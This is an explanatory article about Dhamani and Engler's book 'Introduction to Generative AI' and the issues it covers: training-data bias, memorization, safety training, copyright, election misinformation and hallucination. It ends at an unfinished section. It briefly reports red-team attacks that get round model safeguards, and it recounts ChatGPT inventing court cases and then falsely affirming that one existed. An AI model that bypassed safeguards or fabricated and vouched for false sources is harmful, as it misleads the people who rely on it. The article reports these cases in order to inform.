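# "Introduction to Generative AI" by Numa Dhamani and Maggie Engler

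## The book, its authors, its intended readers and its reviews

*Introduction to Generative AI* (2024) is a book for general readers by Numa Dhamani and Maggie Engler, two machine learning engineers who had spent much of their careers studying how people abuse online services. Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, audio or video resembling the data they learned from. Dhamani and Engler write mainly about large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They explain how these models work and where they fail, describe the legal and social disputes around them, and argue that engineers alone cannot deal with the resulting harms. The technical publisher Manning released the first edition in early 2024 and a revised, much longer second edition in December 2025.

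### Publication and contents

The audiobook of *Introduction to Generative AI* (2023) came out before the print edition, in November 2023 according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher whose subscription library carries the book. That was a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The audiobook runs for about ten hours and had the subtitle "An ethical, societal, and legal overview", which Manning's listing for the print edition omits. The print edition has 336 pages and followed in January 2024 according to Manning, or February according to O'Reilly. In its sales text for the audiobook, Manning asked how readers could get the most out of AI tools in their daily work. For the print edition, it asked instead how the use of such tools would affect society, a question that fits the contents better.

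The first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI* has nine chapters, and only the first two deal mainly with how LLMs came about and how developers train them. Going by the contents list, chapter 3 covers privacy and methods for making models safer, and chapter 4 covers synthetic media and copyright. Chapter 5 is about misuse, from online fraud to election propaganda, and about why LLMs produce false statements. Chapter 6 covers work, education and jobs, and chapter 7 covers relationships between people and chatbots. Chapter 8 gives the authors' advice on responsible use and compares regulation in North America, the European Union and China. The last chapter covers remaining topics, including machine consciousness, environmental costs and open-source models.

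Manning began selling early drafts of the second edition in June 2025. The finished *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition* (2025) has 480 pages and eleven chapters. Manning dates it to December 2025, while Simon & Schuster, the distributor, gives 20 January 2026. One of the two new chapters is on prompt engineering, which means writing and testing the instructions a user gives to a model. The other is on AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The first edition had already touched on both subjects, with a subsection on agents in chapter 8 and some advice on talking to chatbots in chapter 3.

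In their introductory note to the second edition, Dhamani and Engler say they also expanded the technical coverage of models that handle images and sound as well as text, models that reason step by step, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. They added material on data governance, licensing and creators' rights, and on how generative AI is affecting education, labour and investment. Their aim stayed the same, and in the new preface they write that they "again attempt to build an understanding" of how LLMs are trained and on what data.

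### The authors

Dhamani studied physics and chemistry at the University of Texas at Austin, earning degrees in both, and then specialised in natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language. Much of her work has been on influence operations, organised and often covert attempts to steer public opinion. In a podcast interview, Green and Dhamani's *Writing the Book on Generative AI with Numa Dhamani*, she mentions studying health misinformation, conspiracy theories and campaigns by state actors at Twitter, at nonprofits and start-ups, and with governments. She has also been a principal investigator on US Department of Defense research programmes. When the first edition came out, she was a principal machine learning engineer at the AI company KUNGFU.AI. She is now a lecturer at the University of Texas at Austin, according to its page *Numa Dhamani*, and has also taught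 at Georgetown University. Her latest publication is *Trustworthy Generative AI*, a 144-page ebook that Manning's author page *Numa Dhamani* dates to October 2026. It is for people who build AI applications, a narrower audience than that of her book with Engler.

Engler studied electrical engineering at Stanford and has worked in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, which involves protecting users of online platforms from fraud, abuse and harmful content. She has built systems to detect malware and fraud and to moderate content, according to Manning's author page *Maggie Engler*. She wrote a report on generative AI for a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, according to Georgetown University's profile *Margaret Engler*, and developed and taught a data science course at the University of Texas at Austin. When the first edition appeared, she was working on model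 safety at the chatbot start-up Inflection AI. She now does similar work at Microsoft AI.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues, 2024) lists her as a member of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested a family of small language models called Phi-3. Red teaming means testing a system by simulating the behaviour of people who want to misuse it. The team posed as ordinary chatbot users who simply ask for harmful content, and as more skilled users who use known tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Other staff then trained the models further to address the weaknesses the team had found, and the team attacked again. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the team's prompts.

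Sahar Massachi, who wrote the foreword to the first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI*, calls this sort of career "integrity work". Both authors belong to the Integrity Institute, a professional organisation and think tank for people who study why bad things happen on the internet and how to prevent them. Massachi had earlier explained the choice of word on a podcast, in remarks that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2022) reproduces. "Trust and safety" suggests content moderation and policy staff, whereas "integrity" suggests the soundness of a structure, which includes how a system is built and who is abusing it as well as which posts to take down.

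Dhamani gives much the same account of how she came to the book. She told Ron Green, her interviewer, that social media and the internet are "incredibly complex systems" full of people trying to break them, and that years of thinking about those people helped her think about how others might abuse generative AI. The first edition reflects this. It has a chapter on misuse, and the authors return to the subject, and to adversarial attacks, when they list the risks of LLMs in chapter 8. Other parts of the book were less familiar to her. She said she was surprised by how much people use chatbots for companionship and romance, and that she had done little research on consciousness before writing about it.

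### The central claim

Engler announced *Introduction to Generative AI* on her website and summarized its argument that LLMs have built-in technical pitfalls, that generative AI can make existing social problems worse, and that "these sociotechnical challenges require a whole-of-society response". "Sociotechnical" here means involving a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it.

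Dhamani had two reasons for writing, and both lead to that claim. First, she believes that everyone who comes into contact with a technology, not only engineers, needs a general idea of how it works and what it cannot do in order to use it responsibly. Her second reason concerns decisions that no user makes alone. She told Green that engineers need to understand the ethical consequences of what they build, but that society also needs lawyers, ethicists, executives, academics and policymakers who understand the technology.

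On this view, ignorance is a large part of the problem and an accessible book is part of the remedy. That is plausible, since a court that does not know a chatbot can invent a legal precedent will handle the resulting case badly. But understanding a problem does not settle who should pay for solving it or whose interests should give way, and people who understand LLMs very well disagree about both. Dhamani and Engler's answers to those questions therefore have to come from their chapter on practice and regulation.

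The technical pitfalls that Engler mentions originate in how developers make an LLM. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the values slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. Because the text itself contains the answers, nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can use text from across the web. Over an enormous number of these steps, the model learns general patterns, including grammar, style, many facts, and the errors and prejudices of the people who wrote the text.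 Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, that adapts the model to a task such as writing code or a style of behaviour such as answering questions helpfully. Manning's chapter summary *Large language models*, written for the second edition, adds that developers now also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties push the model towards the desired answers. After fine-tuning, the chatbot still writes its replies one token at a time.

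### Intended readers

Manning says that *Introduction to Generative AI* requires no technical experience, and Engler describes it as a book for anyone interested in generative AI. But O'Reilly's catalogue labels the first edition "Intermediate to advanced" and the second "Beginner to intermediate". One heading in chapter 2 of the first edition, on "autoregression and bidirectional token prediction", might well put off a newcomer.

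Reviewers of the first edition on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, mostly agree with Manning about its difficulty. One called it among the best books for introducing "non tech people" to LLMs. Another, who had listened to the audiobook, liked that it gave an overview without intricate technical detail, and the harshest reviewer was annoyed that it was not a technical book. O'Reilly's label for the first edition therefore seems a poor guide to its difficulty. In 2025, a reviewer pointed out that the audiobook often refers to figures that are only in the printed book.

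### Reviews and endorsements

The first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI* has 45 ratings and nine reviews on Goodreads, with the latest review dated May 2025. Ten readers gave it five stars, twelve gave it four, sixteen gave it three, four gave it two and three gave it one. The mean is about 3.5, but the sample is so small that ten more five-star ratings would raise it to almost 3.8.

The two most opinionated reviews came within a month of each other in the spring of 2024. One reader had expected a technical book and found a "cliché-riddled account of the supposed impacts of the technology". He objected to the "woke-minded" treatment of social issues, said that the authors had misrepresented some people's views, and felt he had wasted his time. The other reader, who was anonymous, praised the authors because "they have picked a side" and because they offered a plan for regulating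 AI to reduce bias and protect privacy. The reviewer thought chapter 3 should be required reading, liked the chapter on misuse best, and approved of the book's critical treatment of some prominent AI thinkers.

Both readers found that the book takes a political and ethical position, but they disagree about whether an introduction should. Someone who wants to learn how to build with LLMs, or who wants the social questions left open, will probably side with the critic. Neither review is strong evidence of the book's quality, because the admirer's account had posted no other reviews and the critic's had posted only one.

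Web searches turn up no professional or scholarly review of either edition and no course syllabus that assigns the book, although both authors have taught at universities.

Manning prints endorsements for both editions. These differ from reviews as evidence because the publisher chooses which to print, and several of the endorsers have worked with the authors. Ron Green, who called the first edition "essential", is co-founder and chief technology officer of KUNGFU.AI, where Dhamani worked at the time, and he interviewed her on the company's podcast. Kenneth Fleischmann, who endorsed both editions, is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where both authors have taught. Daniel Rogers endorsed the first edition as a representative of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people, lists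 Dhamani among the organisation's staff but also calls her a data scientist at another company, Yonder, so this tie is less certain than the others.

The most prominent endorser of the second edition is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, where Engler works. He also co-founded Inflection AI and ran it while Engler was there, until Microsoft (2024) announced in March of that year that he would lead its consumer AI business. Microsoft said several of his colleagues went with him, while Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* that most of the staff did. Another endorser, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, heads Microsoft's AI Red Team, and the Phi-3 report lists both him and Engler as members.

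People in Dhamani and Engler's professional circle wrote the forewords. Alice Hunsberger, who wrote the one for *Introduction to Generative AI, Second Edition*, runs trust and safety at an AI start-up and has red-teamed an early version of a large model. In her foreword, she is enthusiastic about the technology but warns that it can "amplify the worst parts of our society". Like Dhamani and Engler, she is a member of the Integrity Institute, where she started a podcast with other members, according to the institute's newsletter, *Presenting*.

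This doesn't make the praise insincere. People who have worked with Dhamani and Engler are well placed to judge their expertise, but less so to judge whether a newcomer to the field will find the book clear or fair. Of the other three endorsers, Edgar Markevicius of Meta endorsed the first edition. Gurdeep Pall of the software company Qualtrics and David Ryan Polgar, founder of the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, endorsed the second. It is unclear whether any of the three knows the authors.

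## Training data as a source of bias, privacy leaks and copyright disputes

Dhamani approaches the legal and social problems of generative AI by looking first at the data that goes into a model and then at what comes out. She applies this to copyright in *Writing the Book on Generative AI with Numa Dhamani*, and the first edition of *Introduction to Generative AI* follows the same order for bias and privacy. Chapter 2 of the book ends with a section on what the training data contains, and chapter 3 is about controlling the output.

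### Bias

Dhamani and Engler write at the start of chapter 2, on O'Reilly's *Training large language models* page, that LLMs emulate human language by "vacuuming up terabytes of text data found online". Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that a small nonprofit has been building since 2008. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) reports that the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes. A filtered version made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario. Nobody can read that much text, so developers rely on automatic filters, and whatever the filters miss ends up in the training data.

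A model learns stereotypes because they help it predict the next word. Suppose that 70% of the training sentences about a nurse use "she". The model will learn to give "she" a probability of about 70%, and if the chatbot always picks the most likely word, every nurse it writes about will be a woman. This can happen even if none of the training sentences are offensive. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Fragile foundations* (2025) makes the broader point that models reproduce and amplify the Western, patriarchal and discriminatory patterns in web data, even though their answers may sound neutral.

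The nurse example also shows why developers can't simply remove bias. A filter can delete pages full of slurs, but a vast number of ordinary sentences link nurses with women, and deleting those would also delete much of what the model could learn about nursing. Besides, most nurses are women, so someone has to decide whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Manning's summary of the second edition makes the first point briefly, saying that societal patterns are deeply encoded in text. Manning's *Data privacy and safety*, which summarizes chapter 3 of that edition, therefore recommends partial measures, including more varied data, further training for safety and checks on the output.

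Web text is also skewed towards English, and models tend to do worse in languages with less text online. The gap is hard to close because languages differ in script, word structure and forms of politeness, and a translation may not fit the culture. The second edition has a section on linguistic diversity, and Manning's summary mentions projects such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and AI4Bharat, which works on Indian ones.

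### Memorization and leaks

Training text also contains names, addresses and phone numbers. A model usually learns only general patterns from such text, but sometimes it stores an exact passage and later reproduces it, which researchers call memorization. Dhamani's main evidence is a study of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, chose GPT-2 because its training text came from the public web, so anything they recovered was already public. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and searched them for text copied from the training data. Memorized text is unusually easy for a model to predict, but so is trivial text like the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's estimates with other measures, such as how much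 a file compression program could shrink each passage. They were most suspicious of passages that GPT-2 predicted easily but that did not compress well.

The researchers selected 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI compare them with the original training data. They found that 604 were memorized. Most were text such as news, log files and licences, but 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The 604 passages are 0.1% of everything the model generated, but the memorized share could be higher because nobody checked the rest.

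Dhamani is right about the danger but gets some details wrong. She told Green the researchers had shown that a prompt with a person's name and the words "credit card number" would return the number if the model had seen it in training. Carlini and colleagues list no credit card numbers among their finds, and they did not look for particular people's data. They do mention earlier work on much smaller models in which attackers already knew what secret they were looking for, such as a social security number, and Dhamani may have confused the two.

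She also said that a model might need to see the information only once or twice. GPT-2 did memorize strings that appeared in only one document, but the nine random strings that Carlini and colleagues list occurred between 10 and 311 times within that document. In a separate test of web links, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and missed three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none without extra hints. Repetition and model size therefore both affect memorization. Removing duplicates from the training data should help, though Carlini and colleagues warn that it will not prevent every leak.

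More recent models still leak training data, at least from famous books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Without bypassing any safeguards, they recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books under copyright, and most attempts produced 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, which the study did not test.

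A good model can guess a short or predictable phrase, so a match with the training data does not always prove memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking how often a model reproduces comparable text that can't have been in its training data. With ten-token passages from Wikipedia, one open model reproduced such text about 24% as often as text from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were false alarms. The evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized longer passages from books held up under this check.

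The book's warning about memorization is better supported for copyrighted books than for the private details that Dhamani stresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reported leaks across 32 languages and attributed most of the apparent leakage to clues in the prompt. For instance, if a prompt contains someone's name and employer, a model may infer their email address without having memorized it. This can still harm the person, but removing the address from the training data would not prevent it.

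### Four ways of making outputs safer

Dhamani and Engler are frank about why companies restrict what their models produce. In the opening of chapter 3, on the page for Manning's *Data privacy and safety with LLMs*, they write that hate speech "could reflect poorly on the company", and they describe safety as "exercising control over the model's generations". The first edition covers four methods of doing this, which differ in how they would handle, for example, a user asking a chatbot for a social media post that degrades a religious minority.

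After a model writes an answer, developers can filter it with a classifier, a separate program trained on labelled examples, which scores the answer for toxicity. If the score is above a set threshold, the user gets a refusal instead. This filter is easy to add to an existing model, but the classifier makes mistakes. A low threshold will also block a historian who quotes old propaganda, and a high one will let through an insult in coded language.

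The second method changes the training text. Before pre-training, developers can delete text flagged by a classifier or a list of banned words. In conditional pre-training, they instead keep the text but label it, so that the model learns to associate one label with acceptable writing and another with toxic writing. When asked for the degrading post, the filtered model has fewer examples to imitate, and the labelled model receives the "acceptable" label along with the request. Either may still write the post, since it can build an insult from ordinary words. Manning's summary calls such methods costly and imperfect at scale. A filter may also delete text that condemns or analyses hatred, and changing the filter later requires retraining the model.

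Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already answer questions. Human raters compare several answers to the same prompt. They should choose a polite refusal over the degrading post. Developers use many such choices to train a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The chatbot becomes more likely to refuse our user's request and similar requests that no rater saw. But raters are expensive, they have to read a lot of unpleasant material, and they can prefer an answer that merely sounds right.

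Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, replaces many of these human judgements with those of an AI. Developers write a set of principles, which might include preferring the answer that is less demeaning to any group. An AI compares the post with the refusal and picks the one that better fits the principle, and its choices then guide training much as the raters' choices do. This is cheaper and spares people from reading the worst material. However, a blind spot in the AI judge can affect many judgements, and people at the company still have to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

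Neither RLHF nor Constitutional AI erases what the model learned in pre-training. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), models trained to behave like chatbots rarely reproduce training data under standard tests, but further fine-tuning can make them reproduce memorized text. Safety training also left some harmful content in the Phi-3 models, which Engler helped to test. This is a good reason to combine the methods, since a filter can catch some of what training misses.

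The second edition adds machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effects of particular material from a trained model. One technique runs training in reverse, adjusting the model's parameters so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text. According to Manning's summary, current techniques struggle to do this properly and often make the model worse at other things. The summary also defines AI alignment, either as a match between a system's goals and those its creators intended or, more broadly, as a match between powerful AI systems and human values. A chatbot that does exactly what its maker wants but treats other people badly could meet the first definition and fail the second.

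### What users type into chatbots

Dhamani told Green that data privacy is "twofold", and that people should think about both what they type and what is in the training data. Companies may keep users' prompts for a time and, depending on their policies and the user's settings, train later models on them. Those models can memorize the prompts, as they can other training data.

She advises leaving out anything sensitive or using privacy-enhancing techniques such as anonymizing, redacting or encrypting the data. She admits that this makes the model less useful but calls it "a worthy trade off". The loss depends on the task. A manager who wants help with a letter about an employee's sick leave loses nothing by replacing the name, but if the manager also removes the diagnosis and the dates, the chatbot can only write a generic letter.

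Some of the techniques she lists do little for an ordinary user. Encryption protects a message on its way to the company, but a chatbot normally has to process readable text to reply. Differential privacy, mainly a tool for developers, adds random noise to a computation so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. Carlini and colleagues point out that it lengthens training, tends to make models less accurate and is hard to apply to web text, where one person's details may be on several pages. For most people, leaving information out of prompts and checking the settings is more practical. Businesses can also pay for versions that do not log sensitive prompts, an option Manning's summary covers.

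### Data protection law and the problem of erasure

Chapter 3 of the first edition has a heading on whether chatbots comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to personal data even when the data is public. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people how it uses their data and should collect no more than it needs. People can ask the company to correct their data and, in many cases, to erase it.

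A company can erase a person's data from a database by deleting the record, but a trained model has no such record, because each piece of training text slightly changes a very large number of values that other text also changes. The company can delete the person's data from its files and retrain the model, which is very expensive, or try unlearning, which has the drawbacks described above. It can also block answers about the person, though the model may still contain the information. Correcting false information is just as difficult. In one passage about a real murder, GPT-2 named the victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer, an error that no single document contained.

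In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case. The Board thus rejected, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a model contains only numbers and so no personal data. Research on memorization is therefore directly relevant to whether the GDPR applies to a model. The Board also accepted that developers may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of asking everyone for consent, provided that people's rights do not outweigh it.

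National authorities have ruled both for and against AI companies. Italy's regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month in the spring of 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI contested. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The answer to the book's question seems to be that a chatbot can comply, depending on the company's legal basis, its safeguards and how much its model has memorized.

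### Copyright and licences

In the United States, the copyright dispute is mostly about fair use, which allows some uses of protected works without permission. *Discit ergo est*, by Mahari and Longpre, explains that courts ask, among other things, how far the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for the original. According to course material from Aalto University, AI companies argue that their models serve a different purpose from the original works because they learn statistical patterns and produce new text. The argument is weaker for datasets created specifically to train AI, since the original and new purposes are the same. Mahari and Longpre helped launch an audit of 1,800 specially curated datasets and think lawyers have given such data too little attention.

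The EU has no general fair use rule, but it has exceptions for text and data mining. Legislators wrote these in 2019 without generative AI in mind, according to The Laboratorium (2024), a law blog.

The first edition also has a section on open-source licences, which let anyone reuse software on certain conditions, such as naming its author or sharing any modified version on the same terms. Carlini and colleagues found 31 memorized passages of code and extended one of them to 1,450 lines. The code almost never came with its authorship notices and terms of use. A programmer who pastes such code into a product could break a licence without knowing it existed.

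Dhamani told Green that training on copyrighted content means "you will get copyrighted content out". That is too strong as a general rule, since most of the attempts by Ahmed and colleagues to recover a book yielded little of it. She is right that copyright does not protect style, which she called a loophole that lets people generate work in the style of artists whose paintings were used to train the model. But the loophole may be narrower than it looks, because the US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory that a flood of AI-generated works in the same genre can harm the market for the originals, even if none of them copies anything. On that theory, imitating a romance novelist's style would still be legal, but its effect on her sales could count against the company that trained on her books. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls the theory untested and unconstitutional.

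In late 2023 Dhamani expected much of this to "play out over the next couple of years", probably with a lot of regulation. She was right about the courts. The Laboratorium put the number of US lawsuits at about 25 in July 2024, and two rulings followed in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of market harm, and he suggested that better evidence could win another case. Ahmed and colleagues, whose own results are the kind of evidence that was missing, point out that neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

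In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, however, a court in Munich ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a model were infringing copies, as were the lyrics ChatGPT produced. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

Companies have also settled. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. In October, Universal Music ended its case against the music generator Udio with a licensing deal. Such settlements pay some creators, and licensing deals resemble the compromises Dhamani hoped for, in which AI can use creative work but not at the artists' expense. But they bind only the parties and leave the general copyright question open.

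Legislators have been slower than she expected. In December 2025, two years after her interview, two committees of the California legislature held a hearing on copyright and AI. The background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) and its Senate counterpart still listed whether training without permission is fair use as a key concern.

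## Misinformation, other misuse and reliance on chatbots

The harm a model can do depends partly on its training data, but much depends on who uses it and for what. In *Writing the Book on Generative AI with Numa Dhamani*, Dhamani separates intentional misuse by adversaries from accidental misuse by people who don't understand a model's limits. Intentional misuse includes a fraudster having a chatbot write scam messages, while accidental misuse includes a lawyer mistaking it for a search engine. Teaching people how LLMs work might help the lawyer, but it could also make the fraudster more effective.

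### Fraud and propaganda

On Manning's page for *Misuse and adversarial attacks* in the first edition, Dhamani and Engler write that people are "endlessly creative when it comes to using new tools". The tools may matter more than the creativity, though, since according to the second edition's page, generative AI leads attackers to put less effort into inventing new methods and more into using proven ones faster and more cheaply.

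Before LLMs, a fraudster could send one clumsy email to a million people or spend an hour writing a convincing email to one person. An LLM can write a million emails that each mention the recipient's employer or hobbies. It can also keep up friendly conversations for weeks in many languages, which helps criminals who befriend their victims before asking for money. Other criminals clone a relative's voice and phone the victim with an invented emergency. Manning recommends calling the relative back and agreeing on a safe word in advance, neither of which requires the victim to recognise a fake voice.

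The second edition of "Introduction to Generative AI" sorts harmful content by whether it is accurate and whether the person spreading it means harm. Misinformation is false material shared in good faith. Disinformation is false material shared to do harm, and malinformation is true material used to do harm, such as a politician's stolen medical records. The same post can change category as it spreads. An operative who posts a made-up polling date is spreading disinformation, but a voter who believes it and warns her friends is spreading misinformation. With an LLM, the operative can cheaply produce fifty versions of the post, each for a different audience.

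Convincing fakes also help people whose real misconduct has been recorded. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend", a term that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its work on synthetic media. A minister recorded taking a bribe can call the recording an AI fake. The excuse becomes more believable as fakes improve and more people hear about them, even if nobody has faked a recording of that minister. Teaching the public to distrust everything would therefore make the problem worse.

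### The elections of 2024 and later

Dhamani said in late 2023 that she was "actually pretty concerned" about generative AI in politics. More than 65 elections were due in 2024, with over two billion voters, and she already knew of a dozen or so uses of the technology in the US presidential race. She also mentioned Slovakia, where fake audio about election fraud circulated a few days before a close vote in the autumn of 2023. In the best-known recording, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

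Many experts shared her concern. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", according to Fortune (2023). The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024.

In 2024, automated phone calls used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The security expert Schneier (2024) also points to a Russian bot farm that used AI to impersonate Americans, and to an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to write fake social media comments. But Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted did not occur in 2024 and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Integrity Institute, to which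 both Dhamani and Engler belong, made a similar argument during the election year. Its *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* describes most of the risks as old ones that social media companies already knew how to reduce.

One reason for the small effect may be that writing propaganda was never the main difficulty. A propagandist usually has to reach and persuade a great many voters, whereas a fraudster can profit if one recipient in ten thousand pays, so text that is easy to produce helps the fraudster more.

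Later experiments suggest that chatbots can persuade voters who are willing to talk to them. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people chat with a model that argued for one candidate in the 2024 US election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it wrong. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to chat with its bot.

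AI fakes may also do harm without changing election results. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, argues that they gradually erode trust in elections. But it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that makes voters distrustful.

### Detection, provenance, media literacy and red teaming

Dhamani and Engler open chapter 4 of the first edition, *The evolution of created content*, with a fake photo of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer coat that fooled many people. They warn that AI media is "quickly becoming indistinguishable from the forms it imitates". If so, detection will become less reliable, because detectors rely on traces that AI tools leave, and better tools leave fewer. Detectors also lead to false accusations, for instance against a student who wrote her own essay.

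Provenance marks offer a way to verify files without having to spot forgeries. A camera or an AI tool attaches a record of where a file came from, and a digital signature reveals any later tampering. This could weaken the liar's dividend, since a journalist could show that the recording of the minister came from a real device. But anyone can strip the mark from a file, and many genuine files never had one. Brookings, a US think tank, calls technical ways of tracing generated media imperfect but considers them progress.

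The second edition also recommends media literacy, including lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to find out what other sources say about it. This is better than general suspicion because it helps people confirm what is true as well as reject what is false. But it assumes that people care whether something is true. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, people shared obviously artificial images of the disaster. When others pointed this out, they shrugged and said the images "felt accurate", as Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told GZERO Media (2024).

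Attackers also target the models themselves. Some try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and others tamper with the material it reads or learns from. The second edition covers red teaming, the kind of testing Engler has done at Microsoft, as a way to find such weaknesses before attackers do. Standard tests use the same questions for every model, whereas red teamers search by hand and with automated tools for failures that nobody thought to test for. Developers can then retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add filters, though red teaming can't prove that no weaknesses remain.

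### Why chatbots invent things

An LLM produces likely text, which makes it fluent but also leads it to make things up. A US court citation, for example, has a predictable form, with the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviated title, a page and a year. A model that has learned from thousands of citations can fill in every part plausibly without checking whether the case exists. The result is a hallucination, a fluent and confident statement that is false or invented. Manning adds that models often fail to challenge a false premise, so a model asked for cases supporting a mistaken argument may well supply them.

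Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by looking up documents and adding passages from them to the prompt. The most likely answer then usually follows those passages, and the user can check the sources. It still fails if the search finds the wrong document or the model misreads the right one.

Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty. Suppose it gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing then can't lower its score. If it instead loses three points for a wrong answer, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, since at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). These numbers are only illustrative, but the second edition has a diagram of an idealized reward scheme for the same purpose. The method depends on how well the model can estimate its own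 chance of being right. Too large a penalty would also make it decline questions it could have answered.

### The lawyer who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a "super search engine". Judge Castel (2023) writes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz asked for cases supporting his argument and that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

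Schwartz cited the cases in a filing of 1 March 2023, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of them. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. The two lawyers submitted extracts that ChatGPT had written. One began as a claim over a man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another cited itself as precedent. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the overbooking case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

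He did not admit what he had done until 25 May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

Dhamani presents this as a case of ignorance, which explains only part of what happened. Schwartz had looked for the overbooking case, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca raised the problem. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

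Lawyers continue to file invented citations, though they can hardly plead ignorance now. In June 2026 a Canadian lawyer who had used them had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest figure of its kind in the country according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. People need to be taught about hallucination, but those who know about it may still not check when they are in a hurry.

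### The helpline chatbot

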